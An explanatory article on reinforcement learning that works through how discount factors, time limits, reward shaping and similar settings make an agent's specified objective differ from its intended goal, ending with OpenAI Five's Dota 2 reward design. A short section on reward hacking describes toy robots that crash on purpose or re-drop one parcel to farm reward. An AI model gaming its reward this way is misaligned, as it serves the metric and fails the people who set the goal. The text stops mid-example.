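# Discount factors, reward shaping and other tuned settings in reinforcement learning: how a specified objective departs from the intended goal

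## Goals, rewards and the settings of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Researchers have applied it to video games, drones, communication networks and, more recently, language models that reason in text before they answer. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers all of these. The designer specifies what earns reward rather than how to do the task, and also chooses settings such as how steeply later rewards lose weight, how long an attempt may last and how often the program tries something at random. Many of these settings are needed for the program to learn well. Some also change which behaviour counts as best, so a program that has learned perfectly can still do something nobody wanted.

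### A robot in a warehouse

For example, in a robot that carries parcels from shelves to a packing station, the control program is the agent, and everything else, including the robot's own wheels and battery, is the environment. Once a second, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes where the robot is, what it is carrying and how much charge remains. The agent then picks an action, such as moving one metre north or putting down a parcel. The environment changes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward might be 1 whenever the robot puts a parcel down at the station and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

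The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines it with five parts: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, the reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next can depend only on the present state and action. If the designer left battery charge out of the robot's state, this condition would fail, because what happens next would also depend on how long ago the robot last visited the charger.

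Rewards arrive one at a time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The sum is the return, and in its usual form it is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward k steps away therefore counts for γ to the power k of its face value. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the agent maximises the expected value of G. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

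With γ = 0.99, a delivery 20 seconds away is worth 0.82 now and one 200 seconds away is worth 0.13, so a direct route earns a higher return than a detour. With γ = 1, both are worth 1. If the robot has one parcel to deliver and nothing else limits its time, it can wander around the warehouse for an hour first and still earn the same return.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and people use it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still matter, although about a third of the total weight still lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the span that holds all but a chosen fraction of the weight. The last column below uses this definition with the fraction set to 1%.

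| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 4,603 |

The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that acts once a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 seconds. If an engineer increases the rate to ten actions a second without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to 10 seconds, and a trip to the charger that used to increase the robot's discounted return may no longer do so.

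### Why designers discount

One reason to discount rewards is that undiscounted returns can be infinite, and policies with infinite returns can't be compared by their returns. A robot that delivers parcels forever collects an infinite undiscounted return whether it delivers one a minute or one a day. With γ below 1 and rewards of limited size, the return is always finite.

A second reason is that sooner may really be better. Money earns interest, customers pay for speed, and a discount factor can encode that.

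The process may also stop. Suppose the robot does not discount at all, but after every step there is a probability of 1 − γ that it breaks down for good. It collects r₀ for certain. It collects r₁ only if it survives one draw, which has probability γ, and r₂ only if it survives two, which has probability γ². The expected total is then the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which is the discounted return again, term by term. So an agent that discounts by γ and an agent that adds up rewards at face value under a constant risk of stopping have the same objective, and the same policies are optimal for both. The average length of a run is 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon.

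This reading gives a way to check whether a chosen γ is plausible. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a process with one control step an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ^175,000 = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. A γ of 0.99 would imply that the process lasts about four days on average.

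The equivalence holds only if the risk of stopping does not depend on where the agent is or what it does, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. A robot that speeds past a staircase is more likely to end its run than one that keeps away from it, and a constant γ cannot represent this difference.

The remaining reason is that discounting makes learning easier, which probably explains much of its use in practice. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that follows from each state and repeatedly revise all the estimates. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that when the environment's probabilities are known, each full sweep of revisions multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth is therefore guaranteed within 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9, but only within about 2,300 at γ = 0.999.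 A lower γ also makes the estimates less noisy by keeping distant chance events out of them, but it introduces a systematic error. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that designers often discount even in tasks that end by themselves, where the sum would be finite anyway. According to *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a lowered γ, even where the goal calls for no discounting.

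Dewanto and Gallagher treat the discount factor γ as part of the task description when it represents a real interest rate or a real risk of breakdown. They call γ artificial, and part of the solution method, when someone imposed it to keep sums finite or to help the algorithm. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the code which kind of γ it contains.

### Goal, objective and learning procedure

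It helps to distinguish three layers. The first is the intended goal, which is what the designer or user wants to happen in the world. For example, they may want a delivery robot to bring the right parcels to the right customers undamaged, without running anyone over. This goal may not be written down anywhere.

The specified objective is the quantity the agent is set to maximise. It includes the reward function, the discount factor, the time limit and the rules for when an attempt ends, which are easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to deliver a parcel quickly. The robot receives a reward of 1 for delivery and a penalty of 0.1 per second, with no discounting, and the attempt ends on delivery or collision. A delivery that takes 30 seconds scores 1 − 3 = −2, while driving into the nearest rack after 3 seconds scores −0.3, so the collision is the better policy under this objective.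 If a collision did not end the attempt, crashing would no longer stop the penalty from accumulating.

The third layer is the learning procedure, which the agent uses to search for a good policy. Its best-known settings are the learning rate and the exploration rate. The learning rate controls how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. If the agent values a move at 5, new experience suggests 9, and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate moves to 5.4. The exploration rate, ε (epsilon), is the probability that the agent takes a random action instead of the one it currently rates best.

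The later cases depend on the difference between the second and third layers. **A setting in the specified objective can change which policy is optimal, while a setting in the learning procedure changes which policy the agent finds.** François-Lavet and colleagues report a proof that Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, reaches the optimal estimates in small problems with a separate table entry for every state and action, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Under the conditions of that proof, the learning rate affects only how quickly the algorithm reaches those estimates. Large neural networks with finite training have no such guarantee, so a poor learning rate can leave the agent with a poor policy, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal. If the objective itself is wrong, better learning brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour.

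Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) presents a small environment that shows the effect of the second layer without any learning. The agent chooses once, at the start, among three routes. The first gives a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, the second gives 10 per step after five, and the third gives 11 per step after six.

- With a time limit of five steps the routes earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is optimal.
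- With no time limit and γ = 0.9 they earn 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is optimal. Lower γ to 0.2 and the first route wins again.
- If the objective is average reward, meaning reward per step in the long run with no discount factor, the third is optimal.

A time limit of 1,000 steps also favours the third route, with 10,934 against 9,950 for the second. The survey's text names the second route here, which looks like a slip. The environment and the rewards stay the same throughout.

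### Settings that belong to two layers

The discount factor, γ, is the most important setting that affects both the learning procedure and the objective. An engineer who lowers γ from 0.999 to 0.99 because training is unstable also changes what the agent is trained to maximise. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that papers typically train agents to maximise a discounted sum of rewards but report the undiscounted total over the last few runs, each of a fixed length.

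The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, provides less obvious examples. Its designers clipped every reward to lie between −1 and +1. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that clipping makes it easier to use one learning rate across many games but introduces a bias. If one target in a game scores 10 points and another scores 200, both give a clipped reward of 1, so an agent that maximises the sum of clipped rewards has no reason to prefer the second. François-Lavet and colleagues also describe changing the termination rule to improve play in games with several lives. The loss of one life is treated as the end of the game, so that the agent learns to avoid it.

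The exploration rate can also become part of the objective, if the objective includes the rewards the agent collects while it is still acting at random. So can temperature, the weight that some objectives give to randomness or to closeness to a reference policy.

Some goals may have no correct discount factor γ for designers to find. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argues that nobody had established that a fixed γ suits general use, for instance as a model of human preferences. His counterexample is an endless walk along a cliff with three parallel paths, where the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. He assigns several such walks values that do not seem irrational at first glance, and shows that no three-state decision process with a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them. Real preferences may not look like this, but the burden of proof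 seems to lie with whoever claims that a fixed γ can represent a goal.

### Shaping, proxies and reward hacking

Rewards for finished deliveries are rare at the start of training, when the robot moves mostly at random. To speed up learning, designers often add rewards for intermediate behaviour, such as 0.1 for each metre the robot moves closer to the station, a practice called reward shaping. Because shaping changes the reward function, it can change the optimal policy, although one form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

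A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for an intended goal that is hard to measure. "Parcels put down at the station" is a bad proxy for a well-run warehouse because the reward function doesn't require a new parcel each time. With γ = 0.99 per second, and counting from the first drop, a robot that picks up and puts down the same parcel every two seconds gets a return of about 50. A robot that delivers a new parcel every minute gets about 2.2. Changing the discount factor can't fix this, because repeatedly dropping the same parcel gives at least as high a return at every γ.

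Reward hacking means earning high specified reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people turn it into a target. The number of parcels put down at the station, for example, may track the warehouse's work quite well until something starts to maximise it.

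## How the discount factor decides between two routes

In the three-route example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.2 changed which route was optimal. With only two routes, it is easy to calculate the exact value of γ at which the choice changes. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that starts at a junction, follows one of two loops back to it and chooses again, forever. The left loop gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the right loop gives a reward of 2 after five steps. There are no other rewards, and the environment is deterministic.

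Suppose that both loops take five steps and that the 2 arrives on the fifth. The left loop then pays 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the right loop pays 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, over and over. The 2 arrives four steps later than the 1, so discounting multiplies it by γ⁴. Because the loops are equally long, the comparison comes out the same on every round, and the right loop gives the higher return when

2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ > 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.841.

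| Objective | Always left | Always right | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| Average reward per step | 0.2 | 0.4 | right |

An agent with γ = 0.8 goes left forever and collects 200 in every 1,000 steps, when it could have collected 400. More training won't change this. (If the 2 counted as five steps away instead of four, the threshold would be 0.871, and the same loop would win in each row.)

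Going left is not a mistake if γ represents a real preference for early rewards. But Naik and colleagues are concerned with tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory or controlling the temperature of a data centre. In these tasks, the operator usually cares about how well the system runs over the long term.

### How the threshold moves

If both loops take n steps and the 2 still comes on the last one, the right loop wins when γ is above 2^(−1/(n−1)).

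| Steps per loop | γ needed for the right loop | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.841 | 6 steps |
| 10 | 0.926 | 13 steps |
| 100 | 0.9930 | 143 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,442 steps |

For any γ below 1, the agent goes left if the loops are long enough. This happens once the loops reach 70 steps at γ = 0.99, and 694 steps at γ = 0.999. The agent then loses half of the available reward, so no fixed γ below 1 is safe for all problems.

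The threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. If the right loop gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 2, the threshold for five-step loops rises from 0.841 to 0.9975, although the wrong choice then reduces the reward by only about 1%.

When the loops differ in length, the agent can complete the shorter one several times in the time it takes to complete the longer one once. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, discusses a robot that serves either a printer, in a five-step loop with a reward of 5, or a mail room, in a ten-step loop with a reward of 20. Two rounds of the printer loop take as long as one mail round, so the mail loop has the higher discounted return when 20γ⁹ > 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹, or γ > 3^(−1/5) ≈ 0.803. The paper's text gives the mail reward as 10, but its threshold and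 its averages of 1 and 2 per step both require 20. Schneckenreither also corrects an earlier publication that put the threshold at 0.75.

Raising γ can also make the choice worse before it makes it better. Take two loops of three steps each. One pays 45 at once and 100 two steps later, and the other pays a single 140 after one step. The first pays more per round, 145 against 140, and it is optimal when

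45 − 140γ + 100γ² > 0,

which holds below γ = 0.5 and again above γ = 0.9. An engineer who raises γ from 0.4 to 0.8 to make the agent more far-sighted would switch it from the better loop to the worse one. Dewanto and Gallagher note this possibility in general: several separate ranges of γ can share the same optimal policy, so the loss from a low γ does not shrink steadily as γ rises.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

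The obvious alternative for a task that never ends is to maximise average reward, which for a given policy is

ρ = the limit, as T grows, of (expected total reward over T steps) / T.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace the study of average reward per step, written ρ, to Ronald Howard's work in 1960. In the two-loop problem, ρ is 0.2 for the left loop and 0.4 for the right, and the right loop's ρ stays higher however long the loops are.

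Dewanto and Gallagher report that in 1962 David Blackwell suggested looking for policies that are optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, and proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. These policies are now called Blackwell optimal. The critical discount factor is the value of γ above which optimizing the discounted objective produces a Blackwell optimal policy. In the two-loop problem, "always right" is Blackwell optimal and the critical discount factor is 0.841.

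The proof uses the fact that each policy's discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The returns of two policies are therefore equal either everywhere or at only finitely many values of γ, and the ranking stays fixed above the last of these values. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that the range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The loops with rewards of 145 and 140 have three such segments.

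A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible average reward, and Blackwell optimality can also distinguish between policies with the same average reward. Schneckenreither gives an example with two loops of two steps, one with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other with rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both average 1 per step, but only the first is Blackwell optimal, because its rewards come sooner and its discounted return is therefore higher at every γ below 1.

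Neither idea gives the agent a way to learn in an environment it doesn't know. In 1993, Anton Schwartz proposed R-learning, a method for average reward. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) still describes it as the basic algorithm of this kind. The agent keeps a running estimate of ρ and subtracts it from every reward before updating its table of values. Suppose the agent goes right and has learned that ρ = 0.4. Its adjusted rewards for a round are −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and +1.6, which add up to zero, so the values stay finite without discounting. A round on the left would give +0.6 followed by four times −0.4, a total of −1. The agent therefore stays on the right, and would do so however long the loops were.

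### Why designers can't just set γ high enough

Every finite problem has a critical discount factor. According to Naik and colleagues, it is hard in practice to pick a γ above it and keep using discounted methods, because the critical value is not known beforehand and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

The critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences and how large those consequences are. An agent that learns by trial and error knows neither at the start. Dewanto and Gallagher plotted the critical value for three families of test environments and found that it changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function. A γ that works for a small version of a task may therefore be too low for a larger one.

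There has been some progress since 2019 on problems that can be fully specified. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, derived a general upper bound on the critical discount factor, so that any γ above the bound is safe. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, tightened such bounds. Their bounds require three numbers: the number of states, the maximum size of the rewards when written as integers, and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. These limits are necessary because the number of states alone does not determine how close the threshold can get to 1. In the five-step problem, moving the right-hand reward from 2 towards 1 pushes the threshold arbitrarily close to 1 without adding any states.

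The safe values can also be too close to 1 to be useful. Allamigeon and colleagues cite results showing that a problem with n states may need an effective horizon of the order of 2^(n/3) steps, which is about a billion steps for 90 states. Coin flips give some intuition for why. If a robot advances one state on heads and returns to the beginning on tails, it needs about two billion flips on average to get 30 heads in a row, and discounting can easily make a reward at the end of that chain negligible. The 2^(n/3) figure is a worst case, and many ordinary problems have much lower thresholds. But a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

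The instability near γ = 1 has a fairly simple cause. Schneckenreither uses a standard decomposition of the discounted value of a state:

value = ρ/(1 − γ) + a part that depends on the state + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

In most problems of interest, ρ is the same for every starting state. The first term then doesn't help to compare states or actions, yet it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In the two-loop problem, going left once and then right forever gives a return 2γ⁴ − 1 lower than going right from the start. At γ = 0.9 this difference is 0.31 out of a total value of 3.2, or about 10%. At γ = 0.999 it is 0.99 out of 399, or 0.25%. A neural network whose value estimates are off by 1% would usually choose correctly at γ = 0.9 but might well choose wrongly at γ = 0.999.

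Learning also takes longer with a higher discount factor. Allamigeon and colleagues note that for some methods that learn without knowing the environment, the amount of data needed for their guarantees to hold grows with the cube of the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply that amount by about 1,000.

Dewanto and Gallagher trained Q-learning agents with different discount factors on a small grid-navigation task whose critical value was about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ settled on policies that earned less reward per step, while agents with a higher γ learned more slowly. A setting near 0.83 reached or came close to the best average reward, and did so faster than settings near 1. This is a good argument for tuning γ where the designer can measure average reward directly, though the search has to start again whenever the task changes. With limited training, a γ below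 the critical value sometimes gives the best results.

### Loops that never become worth leaving

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising γ may not help in problems with cycles. Their example has a start, a middle and an exit. Moving from the start to the middle, or from the middle to the exit, gives a reward of −1. Moving from the middle back to the start gives a reward of γ, equal to the discount factor.

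- An agent that leaves gets −1 − 1 = −2 without discounting, and −1 − γ with it.
- An agent that goes back and forth forever loses 1 − γ on each round, so its undiscounted total falls without limit. Its discounted return is only −1.

The discounted objective therefore prefers the endless loop at every γ below 1, even though the loop has the lowest total reward of any behaviour. This seems to contradict Blackwell's theorem, under which the ranking should settle once γ is high enough.

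The example changes as γ changes, because γ is also one of the rewards. If the step back has a fixed reward of 0.9, leaving becomes optimal once γ exceeds 0.966. If the reward is 0.99, the threshold is 0.997. Any fixed reward below 1 has such a threshold. So the example again shows that no single γ suits every problem, but not that there is a fixed problem in which every γ fails.

Yin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much total reward an agent can lose by training on discounted returns. Two terms of the bound shrink as the agent's value estimates improve. The third is proportional to (1 − γ) times the maximum length of a run, and training does not reduce it. For runs of at most 1,000 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts this term to a tenth. If a run can go on forever, the bound is infinite for every γ below 1 and so guarantees nothing, though the actual loss may still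 be small.

For this example, they propose leaving γ alone and assigning a value of 2/γ to reaching the exit. Leaving then has a discounted return of −1 + γ, which is higher than the loop's −1. This works, but the exit's value becomes another number that someone has to tune.

### Does discounting define a best policy?

Naik and colleagues argue that discounted reinforcement learning usually has no well-defined best policy for never-ending tasks.

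A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted return from every state is at least as high as that of every other policy. When an agent can store a separate action for each state, such a policy always exists. Realistic problems have far too many states for this, so designers use function approximation, in which a neural network or another compact formula computes the action from the state's features. A network of limited size can't represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others. The definition then gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of policies have no ranking.

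For example, imagine a machine that alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever it does. Its controller can't distinguish them and has to use the same action in both. Action A pays 1 in X and nothing in Y, while action B pays nothing in X and 1.2 in Y. With γ = 0.8 the returns are:

| Policy | Return from X | Return from Y | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0.5 |
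| Always B | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.6 |

A is better from X and B is better from Y. Mixing the two at random doesn't help, because using A more often raises the return from X but lowers the return from Y. This controller can't distinguish the states. If it could, it would do best from both by using A in X and B in Y. Under average reward, B ranks above A.

Policies can be compared by specifying how likely the agent is to start in each state. If it starts in X with probability p and in Y otherwise, averaging the two returns with these weights gives every policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. In the example, A has the higher average if p is above 10/11, and B does if p is below. Dewanto and Gallagher give this average over starting states as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters directly.

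Naik and colleagues reject this reply for never-ending tasks because they think it gives too much importance to the beginning of the agent's life. The agent may never return to its starting states, and after a long time it may be in situations that look nothing like them, so maximising short-term reward from those states makes little sense.

They propose weighting each state by the fraction of time the agent spends there in the long run. The machine spends half its time in X and half in Y, so the weighted return of A is (2.78 + 2.22)/2 = 2.5, and that of B is 3.0. Dividing each policy's average reward by 1 − γ = 0.2 gives the same numbers. In general, discounted return weighted this way equals ρ/(1 − γ), where ρ is the policy's average reward, so it ranks policies exactly as average reward does at every γ. The discount factor would then be a setting of the learning procedure with no effect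 on the objective.

Common algorithms don't maximise this weighted return, however. Q-learning compares the two loops from the junction, where the agent has to choose. With γ = 0.8, the agent goes left, although the weighted return is 1 for the left loop and 2 for the right. In practice, therefore, γ changes the objective.

The paper's title seems to me to overstate this argument. Once someone has specified the starting states, maximising discounted return from them is an ordinary optimisation problem, and it may even be the right one if each run starts afresh. A problem remains in never-ending tasks, where the starting states become another part of the specified objective. They can determine which policy scores highest, and a designer may never have thought of them as a statement about the goal.

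### Learning without a discount factor

Average reward avoids these problems in theory, but for a long time few algorithms combined it with large neural networks. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts soft actor-critic to use average reward. Soft actor-critic is a popular discounted algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and it also rewards some randomness in the agent's actions.

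Their motivating example is Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. Standard soft actor-critic performs poorly on it with the default γ of 0.99. It can solve the task after careful tuning, but the result remains sensitive to γ. Adamczyk and colleagues tested their own average-reward version on Swimmer and five other locomotion tasks, with 20 random seeds each, against three earlier average-reward algorithms. They report that it learned fastest and reached the best final performance, while the earlier algorithms made no meaningful progress on some of the harder tasks, including the humanoid. Because the comparison is among average-reward methods, it is stronger evidence that their algorithm is a good one of that kind than that dropping γ helps.

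Their method also needs a new setting, a penalty for falling over. When a simulated robot falls, the simulator puts it back on its feet, so without a penalty, falling may barely reduce the reward per step that the agent maximises. Earlier work used a fixed penalty of 100. Adamczyk and colleagues tie the penalty to the agent's recent rewards, and they say that even defining the best penalty is an open question. The penalty is part of the specified objective, as γ was, because it determines how much extra speed makes up for a fall.

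One compromise keeps γ but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the large uninformative term from the values. Results so far are mixed. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) applied this to robots that don't return to a starting pose after a fixed time, and performance still declined on some tasks when γ was large.

The theory of average reward is also less complete than that of discounting. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that without γ, errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink and the equations for the values have more than one solution. Adding the same constant to every value gives another solution, so an algorithm needs a rule to stop the estimates from drifting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on efficient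 average-reward algorithms, with many fundamental statistical questions still open.

### What average reward leaves out

Events that happen only a finite number of times don't affect the long-run average reward. Suppose a robot takes the right-hand loop forever but knocks over a rack on its first day, for a penalty of 1,000. After 10,000 steps its average is 0.3 per step instead of 0.4. After a million steps it is 0.399. In the limit it is 0.4, the same as for a robot that never touched the rack, so both policies are optimal by average reward.

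The same problem affects any task that ends. If the agent earns no rewards after it finishes, its long-run average is zero whatever it did before. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling such a task as one that restarts after each attempt, with one extra step for the reset. The averages are then informative, but the goal can change when attempts vary in length. Counting the reset step, an attempt that earns 5 in 10 steps averages 0.45 per step, and one that earns 20 in 100 steps averages 0.20. An agent maximising average reward would choose the first, while someone who gets only one attempt would prefer the second.

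Blackwell optimality correctly favors the careful robot, which has a higher discounted return at every γ. But one-off losses affect which policy is Blackwell-optimal only when the average rewards per step are equal. If knocking over the rack opened a shortcut that raised the average from 0.4 to 0.41, the Blackwell-optimal policy would be to knock it over. The extra 0.01 per step would take 100,000 steps to make up for the 1,000 lost, so if the owner scrapped the robot after 10,000 steps, it would still be 900 behind.

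## Dota 2: training on a discount factor and rewards that were not the goal

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a large-scale system called OpenAI Five to win matches of the video game Dota 2. The training objective differed from that goal because it discounted future rewards by a factor γ and included 21 kinds of reward, only one of which was for winning. The system still beat the world champions.

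Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, and each team defends a base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network to control the five heroes, and it learned by playing against current and past versions of itself. It chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their goal was the highest possible probability of beating professional players, but that in practice they maximised a reward function with additional signals.

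### The rewards

These are some of the main weights:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | the hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero that made the kill |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero that gained it |
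| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | the hero that gained it |

Destroying a barracks earns more reward than winning the game. Killing an enemy carries a penalty because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and the total would otherwise be too high. Berner and colleagues chose the weights at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. They modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees don't apply, so the best policy for these rewards may not be the best policy for winning.

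OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, so that the two teams could not both gain from the same events. It multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. After 40 minutes, the other rewards had 13% of their original value, which made winning matter relatively more.

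A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward.

Suppose a hero can die, losing 1 unit of reward, so that a teammate gains 3. The five heroes' rewards add up to 2 whatever the value of τ, an average of 0.4 each. At τ = 0.3, the hero that dies receives −0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.58. At τ = 0.8, it receives −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.12. Its reward for the sacrifice is positive only when τ is above 0.71.

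OpenAI wanted the whole team to succeed, which corresponds to τ = 1, but it started training with τ = 0.3 and raised τ as training went on. A low τ makes basic skills easier to learn because each hero's reward depends mostly on what that hero did. In small-scale tests, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, and about 0.5 was best somewhat later.

### The schedule for γ

OpenAI also raised γ during training, from 0.998 to 0.9997 (OpenAI, 2018). It reported that this lengthened the half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight, from 46 seconds to five minutes. Solving γ^k = 1/2 gives k = ln 0.5 / ln γ, which is 346 steps for the first value and 2,310 for the second. At 7.5 steps a second, these are 46 and 308 seconds, which match the reported figures.

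The 2019 paper gives different numbers because it describes a later training run, which began on 30 June 2018, and reports the effective horizon in seconds of game time instead of the half-life. That horizon increased from 60 to 840 seconds.

| Stage | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 post, start | 0.998 | 67 s | 46 s | 0.00000002 |
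| 2018 post, end | 0.9997 | 444 s | 308 s | 0.07 |
| 2019 paper, start | 0.9978 | 60 s | 42 s | 0.000000002 |
| 2019 paper, end | 0.99984 | 840 s | 582 s | 0.24 |

At the start of training, a win 20 minutes away added practically nothing to a hero's return, and the agent was learning to gain gold and experience and destroy towers. Even at the end of training, such a win added only about 1.2, the same as every hero gaining 200 gold at the start of a game.

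The final γ also made early wins worth more than late ones. Suppose a team can attack now, with a 60% chance of winning in 20 minutes, or build up its strength first, with a 65% chance of winning in 40 minutes. Once the opponents' reward is subtracted, a win counts as +5 and a loss as −5. With an 840-second horizon and no other rewards, the expected discounted return would be 0.24 for attacking now and 0.09 for building up first. Building up wins more games, but has the higher discounted return only if the horizon is longer than about 49 minutes.

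### Longer horizons and win-or-loss rewards

To test the effect of γ, Berner and colleagues continued training an agent that had been trained with a 180-second horizon, using horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. They then measured how often each version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, but the gains shrank at the top of the range.

A second full training run, called Rerun, suggests that the exact final value wasn't critical. Rerun started from scratch in the finished environment. It raised the horizon from only 180 to 360 seconds and team spirit from only 0.3 to 0.8, because it reached the original agent's level before the further planned increases. It went on to win over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, using about a fifth of the computing power.

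OpenAI also tried rewarding only wins and losses in the simpler one-against-one version of the game. This made training about ten times slower. The agent reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from match results, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with the full set of rewards.

Berner and colleagues trained an agent for the five-player game with win-or-loss rewards and a one-hour horizon. On the paper's TrueSkill scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the world champions 254. The win-or-loss agent reached 155, but it needed far more games than an agent trained on the full set of rewards. It played the beginning of games less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The run changed both the rewards and γ, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the slower learning. It was also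 a small-scale test, so it doesn't show how good such an agent could become.

### Match results

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, in August 2018. The paper lists 12 games against high-profile teams from October 2018 onward, and OpenAI Five won all of them, including a 2–0 victory over the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. These matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items.

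OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, the win rate is still about 99%.

### Why a shorter horizon can give a better policy

A lower γ shortens the agent's horizon but also makes its estimates less noisy. With limited experience, this can matter more than the lost foresight, so it can make sense to begin training with a one-minute horizon even though the goal is to win a 45-minute game.

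For example, suppose an agent chooses between action A, which gives an immediate reward of 1, and action B, which gives none. Fifty steps later, a coin flip gives a reward of +10 or −10, whichever action the agent chose. A's expected return is therefore higher by 1. The agent tries each action once and compares the returns.

- With γ = 0.99, the coin flip counts for ±6.05. If A's flip comes up −10 and B's comes up +10, the agent concludes that B is better. This happens a quarter of the time.
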